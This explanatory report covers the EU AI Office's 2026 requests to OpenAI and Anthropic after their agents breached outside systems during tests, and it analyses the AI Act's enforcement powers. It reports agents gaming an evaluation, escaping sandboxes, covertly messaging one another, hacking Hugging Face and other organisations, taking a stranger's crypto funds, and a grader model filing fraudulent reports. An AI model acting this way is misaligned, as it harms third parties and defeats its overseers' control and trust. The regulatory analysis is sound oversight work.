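# The EU AI Office's October 2026 information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as a first test of AI Act enforcement

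## The summer 2026 breaches and the EU rules for large AI models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Part of it governs general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models. In October 2026 it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents from both companies had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. An agent is an AI model that carries out many-step tasks by using software tools itself. The break-ins happened during security tests, and nobody at either company had told the agents to attack real targets. Some of the models had never been on sale, which matters because many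 of the Act's duties begin only when a provider places a model on the EU market.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had found and stopped an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models on its site and had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

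OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran the test, ExploitGym, inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with hacking so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck found flaws in an internal service for downloading software packages. They used the service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them.

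OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that by 13 July the agents had run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answer through an easier cheat, but they kept going because material online suggested that the grading program would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

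The number of agents became clear only with an outside review. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, the public had thought that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The 700 were separate runs of the same few models, each with its own test task. OpenAI set the period that the count covers, 7 to 13 July. This excludes the agents'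 earlier use of the internet in May and June, and the days up to 19 July, when agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI names two models in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, although the copies being tested ran without the commercial version's safeguards. The other model, which carried out most of the intrusion, was a research prototype that few OpenAI staff used and the company never meant to release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, so the prototype's involvement gives OpenAI a defence it might not have if only GPT-5.6 Sol had been involved.

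One of OpenAI's agents also broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on Modal's servers. Agents then used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) made this public on 28 July. Modal says that its own platform was not breached and that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI's report supports this account, which would make Modal's customer, rather than Modal, the second organisation breached. OpenAI said the same day that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the attack. They only read the contents of two of them.

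It is harder to say when OpenAI knew. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package service. OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. An alert on 19 July started the real investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they had been tracking the same stolen credentials.

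OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at the company, said at the Black Hat security conference in August that staff had not realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The law requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and that period could begin weeks earlier if it is counted from the early signals rather than from Hugging Face's disclosure.

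### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using.

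Anthropic ranked the case involving Claude Opus 4.7 as the most serious. In four runs, the model attacked a real company whose web domain happened to match the fictional target's name, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to gain further access. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

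Anthropic describes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, and contrasts them with OpenAI's case. The contrast is fair in one respect, because Claude used access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a security barrier using a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's record on detection is weaker. The earliest incidents date from April, but the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. If OpenAI had not gone public, these break-ins might have stayed unknown for much longer.

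Anthropic later searched far more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta also blamed Irregular for wrongly giving a Meta model internet access during a test. A provider's duty to control risk therefore extends in practice to the work of its contractors, whose mistakes can affect several laboratories at once.

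### A longer list of incidents

Such cases seemed to multiply through the autumn. On 9 September *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported more targets. Researchers had also documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents, going back to mid-May, on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki from Graz in Austria that the agents had used as a message board. OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks. It said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 11 September researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a registry for Ruby code (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Australian magazine Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data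 portal in June and that the Australian government had heard of it only in September. OpenAI's own public list had 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model under test made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

The list is poor evidence that such cases are becoming more frequent. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later, so the count grew in the autumn largely because people had started looking. The models' growing capability is probably also a factor, since OpenAI has observed that their ways of cheating become more complex as they improve. The most recent case on the list is from 6 October, when a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

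| Case | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude at three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | From mid-May 2026 | Some weeks before early September | Early September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
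| OpenAI model and the cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | September | Mid-October |

### Systemic-risk models and the four duties

The AI Act places fairly light duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, each must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of systemic-risk models have heavier duties. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most powerful general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a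 whole.

According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can enter this tier in two ways. It may have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The AI Office's rough threshold for a general-purpose model is a hundredth of that. The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission has acknowledged in its published answers that some models below the 10²⁵ threshold may pose systemic risks too. OpenAI says its July prototype is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size alone would be a weak reason for treating the two differently.

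Article 55(1) gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- **Evaluation.** Providers must test their models with standardised, up-to-date methods and document the results. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. ExploitGym and the capture-the-flag exercises are broadly tests of this sort, so the breaches grew out of an activity that the law itself encourages.
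- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The wording, in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, extends to risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The mention of development is awkward for anyone who argues that the Act has nothing to say before release. The Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, as McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported.
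- **Incident reporting.** Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is an event that causes one of several defined kinds of grave harm, so an agent can misbehave badly without triggering the duty.
- **Cybersecurity.** Providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, a duty that Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists alongside the other three. The obvious worry behind such a rule is that outsiders might steal a model. In July the intruders in OpenAI's research cluster were OpenAI's own models.

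Commission officials told Reuters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". These private briefings show some willingness to cooperate, but they do not establish that either company filed a report that meets Article 55, or filed it in time.

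The four duties are short and general. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which adds detail, including reporting deadlines. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by another adequate means.

### The AI Office and the two start dates

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, rather than the member states' national authorities. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the office has more than 125 staff in six units, one of them for AI safety. They include lawyers, economists and technology specialists, and much of their work is promoting AI in Europe, for example in health care and industry. To enforce the rules, the Commission can evaluate models, request information and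 corrective measures from providers, and impose sanctions. McNeil reported that the Commission announced 38 additional people to monitor AI companies as enforcement was about to begin.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them against providers of general-purpose models only started on 2 August 2026. News reports that summer tended to merge the two dates. Foo, for example, wrote of an Act that "kicks in on August 2", although OpenAI and Anthropic had by then been under the rules for general-purpose models for a year. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed a separate set of duties, for high-risk AI systems, to 2027 and 2028. Cornelißen points out that this postponement left the rules for general-purpose models in place.

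The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three cases and both companies' first public disclosures all fall in the year between the two dates. During that year the Act already required providers to assess risks and report serious incidents, but the AI Office could not yet compel an answer or fine anyone for failing to comply. In the wiki case, the agents' edits began in mid-May, before the Commission's powers started, but OpenAI publicly confirmed them on 5 September, five weeks after.

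## What the AI Office asked, August to December 2026

The AI Office seems to have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice. In August it sent broad questions on safety and copyright to AI companies around the world, probably including these two. In the autumn, most likely in October, it asked the two companies about the break-ins. Press reports often treat the two rounds as one, partly because the Commission named neither company as a recipient until 9 October. By early December both had replied, and Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which would open a case on a suspected breach of the Act.

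| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about their incidents | Unnamed Commission officials |
| 24 August | First formal requests go out to AI companies | The Commission confirmed the requests; the exact day comes from a lawyer for providers |
| September | The Commission confirms an incident report from OpenAI on the German-language wiki | Commission spokesperson, who gave no filing date |
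| 9 October | The Commission's technology chief names OpenAI and Anthropic | Interview on the record |
| After 9 October, probably the same month | Requests about the break-ins | Commission web page; the month comes from press reports |
| By 4 December | Both companies reply | Commission spokesperson |
| December or January | Formal proceedings may open | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |

### Informal contacts in July

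After the two companies' private briefings, one Commission official expected them to "report to us more information as we speak", according to Reuters' 31 July story as carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar account, possibly from the same officials. It is unclear exactly what the companies handed over that month.

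In July, Article 55 already required the companies to submit incident reports. The Commission could ask for more information, but providing it was voluntary. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, had said before the summer's incidents that requests for information would "become mandatory" once the AI Office had its full powers in August 2026, Agence Europe reported.

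### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office's document was titled "Simple request for information", which he thinks understated its significance. Supervision had been very cooperative until then, he writes, but the AI Office now expected providers to have worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

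Virkkunen described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which appeared on 26 August. The requests had two strands. The safety and security strand covered:

- how companies protect their models, both against hacking and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
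- how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public.

The other strand dealt with copyright and transparency. Many providers had published very little or none of the required summary of their training data. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published the summary form or had not answered its earlier informal questions about copyright.

Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv gives a figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright strand only. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent its request to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She appears to have meant the safety strand. However, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and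 Asia had received questions on safety, security and training.

Both versions could be roughly right. By Mätzler's account, providers of systemic-risk models received questions about Article 55 in addition to those sent to providers of general-purpose models. "More than 30" would then be the total number of recipients, and only the companies with the most capable models would have received the full set of safety questions.

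The law obliges companies to answer. If a company does not, according to Euractiv, the Commission can send another request and fine the company if it still fails to reply. The word "simple" may refer to this two-stage procedure. Under it, a company could probably ignore the first request without being fined for silence, but it risks a fine if it gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer.

The August questions were about companies' general practices. Virkkunen did not list any particular break-in among the topics, despite the summer's incidents, though she did mention an AI stealing a model, which is close to an escape. The timing also limited what the AI Office could ask. It sent the requests two days before OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its review, so the public did not yet know how many agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those publications, and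 reports of further targets in September, gave the AI Office good reason to ask more specific questions.

Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knew for certain who had received the August letters. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

### OpenAI's incident reports

Some information reached the Commission by a different legal route, incident reporting. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about DseWiki, the wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents' edits had begun in mid-May, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported in time. Euractiv had earlier reported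 that OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act.

Regnier also said that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they were planning. He did not say that OpenAI's report fell short, but his emphasis suggests that the AI Office may not have been satisfied with it. A request for information lets the Office choose the questions, whereas a company initially decides for itself what to put in an incident report.

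### Virkkunen's statements in October

On 9 October Virkkunen told the European Newsroom, a network of news agencies, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. She had not previously named any of the companies. She said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, but did not identify them. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the news that afternoon, under a headline about Brussels demanding information from the two American companies. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried the fuller agency report three days later.

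In the same interview, Virkkunen said that competition might push some companies to release products they had not tested enough. She thought the industry's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This advice would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an unreleased prototype carried out most of it during the kind of testing she wanted companies to do more of.

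Also on 9 October, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission convened the meeting to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models. The agenda also included monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

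The Commission published the text of Virkkunen's opening remarks, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, a question central to the summer's incidents.

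Virkkunen spoke about the requests again on 14 October, at the International AI Summit in Dublin. She said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", with requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission published this speech too. As Constantin pointed out, she named no companies in it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) presents Dublin as the place where she revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, but she had done that in an interview five days earlier.

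The confusion probably comes from a Euronews story published on the day of the speech, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which linked the requests directly to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's three cases. Euronews also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent its requests after judging the documents insufficient.

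This last claim is plausible, given Regnier's remark in September, but its only source is Euronews. Bot Mutiny and Constantin both repeat the Euronews report, and Constantin notes that her publication had not verified it. It is also unclear whether the documents the AI Office found inadequate were the material the companies supplied in July, their public reports or something else.

### One round of requests or two

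It is unclear from these statements whether the AI Office sent new requests in October or Virkkunen was naming companies that had received the August ones, though both probably happened.

Her October remarks fit the August requests closely. She spoke of the "first" requests, and the three topics she listed in Dublin are the same three she had described to Euractiv in August. The request she discussed went to Chinese companies as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese companies had no known part in the summer's break-ins, so this was presumably the general request. Inside IT read the interview the same way, and presented the names as information the Commission had left out when it confirmed its requests to more than 30 companies.

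OpenAI and Anthropic probably received the August safety questions, but Virkkunen said that month that some providers did not receive the request because the Commission was already talking to them closely. That could easily describe the two companies, which had both been in contact with the Commission since July.

The evidence for a second round is stronger, because it comes from the Commission itself. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, states that since the 9 October meeting the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "recent loss-of-control incidents". The AI Office could not have included those questions in its letters of 24 August, so it must have sent at least one more set after 9 October.

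The exact date is harder to establish. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting, places the requests in October. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had already asked about the two incidents. If that is correct, the Office either sent the new requests within five days of the panel's meeting or had sent an earlier one without the panel's involvement. Euronews may also have wrongly assumed that the general August questions covered the incidents. The Commission's wording is consistent with several requests sent over a number of weeks.

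### The questions about the break-ins

According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result. Stanciuc relays that Bloomberg's sources similarly said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether any EU-based organisations had been hit.

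The request for all instances is the broadest of these. It reaches well beyond the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three, and would cover any escapes that neither company had made public. According to the Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises, members of the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents might be going unreported, and that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices were inadequate. A full answer would let the AI Office compare the companies' lists with the incident reports they had filed, and ask whether any case missing from the reports had met the Act's definition of a serious incident.

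Whether the EU was affected matters mainly for the Commission's authority to act. The Act is concerned with risks that have a significant impact on the EU market, and the Commission's case is easier to make if the harm reached Europe. OpenAI would find it difficult to simply deny that the EU was affected, because DseWiki is from Graz, Austria, and Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. But an effect on some European users is much less than a significant impact on the whole market.

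The question about changes since the incidents is the closest to Regnier's comment on incident reports. It also covers the companies' conduct after the break-ins, which happened before the AI Office had any powers. If a company had left a known weakness in place after 2 August, the AI Office could find fault with it without relying on events from July. The answers may be more useful to the AI Office than further detail on the attacks, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already described at length.

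### The replies and the December report

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said the proceedings could open in December, though the decision might slip to January. Stanciuc reports that the same people said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then focus more on how the companies prepared for their tests than on what the agents did.

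A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". This confirms that both companies replied, but not when or how fully. It is consistent with Bloomberg's report, since officials can prepare a case while they are still reading the replies. When Stanciuc wrote her article on 6 December, proceedings were expected but had not yet opened.

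The spokesperson's statement corrects some of the earlier coverage. In October, Euronews wrote that the EU "is investigating" the two companies, and Constantin's article used the same verb. The word is fair in everyday language, because the AI Office was gathering facts about suspected problems. But legally, the Commission had not opened a case or accused either company of breaking the law, and the requests did not commit it to doing either.

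OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Euractiv in August or to Bloomberg in December, and Bot Mutiny notes that the Euronews report contained no response from either company. It is therefore not known whether they have disputed the AI Office's right to ask about testing or simply answered its questions.

### In what sense the case is a first

The rules were already in place, and the Commission had used its power to enforce them before it asked about the break-ins. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission first used its new powers with the August requests, and Borak also called those requests its first regulatory move under the law. The Commission sent them to more than 30 companies, and much of what it asked was unrelated to rogue agents.

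The autumn requests appear to be the first time the AI Office has used its compulsory powers to follow up specific incidents at specific companies. They are also the first time it has used those powers in a case where the Act may not apply at all, because the models were being tested. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews had this in mind when it described the cases as the first test of the limits of the EU's rules.

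So far the test has been mild. A company can answer questions about its experiments without conceding that the AI Act covers them, and the Commission can ask without deciding which duty, if any, the company has broken. Formal proceedings would make it much harder to leave those questions open, because the Commission would then be pursuing a suspected breach.

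## The Commission's view that its existing powers are enough

While the AI Office was sending out its questions, the Commission repeatedly said that it needed no new law to deal with AI agents that break out of tests. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP story, summarizes the argument that the AI Act already makes companies assess and reduce the risks of their models, and threatens them with massive fines or even bans. The Commission does have these powers, but some are harder to use than officials' statements suggest, and some published accounts misstate the size of the fines.

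### The statements of September and October

At the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the AI Act was "fully enforced". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who cites AFP for these remarks, points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

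Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Asked about this proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Virkkunen gave a fuller defence on 9 October, telling Reuters that Europe was "well equipped" to deal with very capable models and that the Act "covers the whole life cycle", according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some technology companies had called the rules outdated. She replied that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring, according to the Reuters text that Dunya News published as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Five days later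 in Dublin, she said the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes Euronews.

The best argument for this position is that the Act's main duties are not tied to any particular technology. A provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, whether they come from a chatbot or from hundreds of agents working together. These duties could therefore apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if lawmakers did not foresee it. The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include models still under test, although legal experts disagree about that. A new law would also probably come too late for the current generation of models, since the EU could not enforce the AI Act's rules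 for general-purpose models until two years after adopting it.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office could get access to models, run independent evaluations, require safeguards and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". But he thinks the office needs more resources, expertise and political backing.

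Regnier's phrase "fully enforced" goes too far, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 also generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. This extra time does little to help OpenAI and Anthropic here, because the commercial models involved in the summer's break-ins are newer.

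### The options in ZDF's explainer

On 10 October the German public broadcaster ZDF published an explainer on what the EU can do, ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. It draws on AFP's reporting, including an unnamed EU official's remarks to the agency. In ZDF's account, the EU relies first on companies' reports on the risks of their own models, while its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests the most important models itself. The Commission can request more information, which is a first step towards a possible investigation, and it can impose fines. In theory it can also ban a model from the European market, but ZDF reports that Brussels is not currently discussing this. The explainer also quotes critics who doubt that the EU will enforce its rules strictly.

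ZDF's short guide is good, but it simplifies the law in several places. ZDF writes that companies must submit reports that estimate risks and describe cyberattacks and security flaws. Under the Act, a provider must report serious incidents without waiting for the Commission to ask. It must also draw up other documentation, but has to hand this over only on request. Regular risk reports are mainly a commitment under the Code of Practice.

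A system that depends on companies reporting on themselves is weak because they may not report. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about its agents' May activity on RubyGems.

ZDF also leaves out that the AI Office prefers to start by talking with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers discuss how they assess and reduce risks, as "a first tool of choice". The AI Office has held these talks since 2025 and planned to continue them after August 2026, using its formal powers only where talks were not enough. If it has kept to this approach, its autumn requests suggest that talks with OpenAI and Anthropic had not given it what it needed.

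### Requests for information: Article 91

The Commission can send a request without suspecting a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it may ask for the documentation that a provider must keep, or for any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. It may also send a request on behalf of the Scientific Panel, if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its work. The AI Office can, but does not have to, hold talks with the provider first, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

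Providers have fairly modest protection at this stage. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they submit. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the company can also ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline. These procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

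The word "simple" in the title of the August letters probably comes from EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both distinguish a simple request from a request by formal decision. Under both, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to either kind of request, but it can fine a company for not answering only if it made the request by decision. The word does not come from Article 91, which provides for only one kind of request.

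Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91, so a company that ignored even the first letter would risk a fine. Euractiv reported in August that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for not replying, but that probably describes how the Commission intends to act, not a limit on its powers. A company facing a fine for silence would still have an argument, because the warning that Article 91 requires in the letter covers only fines for bad answers, and the word "simple" in the title would support that argument.

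### Evaluations and access to models: Article 92

An evaluation goes further, because the AI Office can test a model for itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may do this to check a provider's compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and for this purpose it need not request information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

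The Commission can demand access to a model through an API (the interface that lets other software use it) or by other technical means, including access to source code. Under its procedural rules, inspectors may ask for the model's weights (the numbers set in training), access to the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the inspectors do.

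The Commission must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and specify the technical conditions. It may bring in independent experts, and a provider can object if it doubts their independence. The Commission must consider, among other things, any contracts between an expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointing people from organisations such as METR, whose researchers worked at OpenAI's offices in the summer, if their access depended on a contract.

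Article 92 allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access to a model. The summer's incidents raised both subjects. The article gives the Commission some support for asking what happens inside a laboratory, although a company could argue that it covers only tests of models already on the market.

The Commission might learn less about the break-ins from an evaluation than it would like. Inspectors could test whether GPT-5.6 Sol still tries to escape from a sandbox. But the July attack also depended on a flawed package service and on staff not following up on alerts, and Anthropic's cases began with a misunderstanding with a contractor. The AI Office would learn about those failures mainly from documents and people.

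ENISA does test the most important models, as ZDF says, but this is separate from Article 92, which gives the agency no role. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. There is no sign that the Commission used its compulsory powers to get this access. ZDF adds that ENISA waited months for it because the US temporarily stopped exports, and that the EU official who spoke to AFP conceded this could happen again.

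### Corrective measures and recall: Article 93

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request several kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright, training-data summaries and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
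- restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The list does not mention Article 55, which covers risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, the duties most relevant to the summer's break-ins. The Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55, but it apparently has to complete an evaluation before it can make the company change its safety practices. Regnier was right that the Commission can demand risk reduction, but he did not mention this condition.

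Strangely, Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the much harsher steps of withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission would probably want one anyway, since a court would expect solid evidence that a recall was "necessary and appropriate".

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for finished AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, such as Claude, the two would be nearly the same, because in either case the company would turn off access in the EU. Recalling a model whose weights anyone can download would be nearly impossible. Neither measure would have much effect on the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had never put it on the market.

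ZDF writes that the Commission can ban individual functions or whole models. Strictly, Article 93 lets the Commission request a measure, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Article 93 does not mention individual functions, but the Commission could probably address them by requesting either a measure to reduce risk, which requires an evaluation, or a partial restriction on the model's availability.

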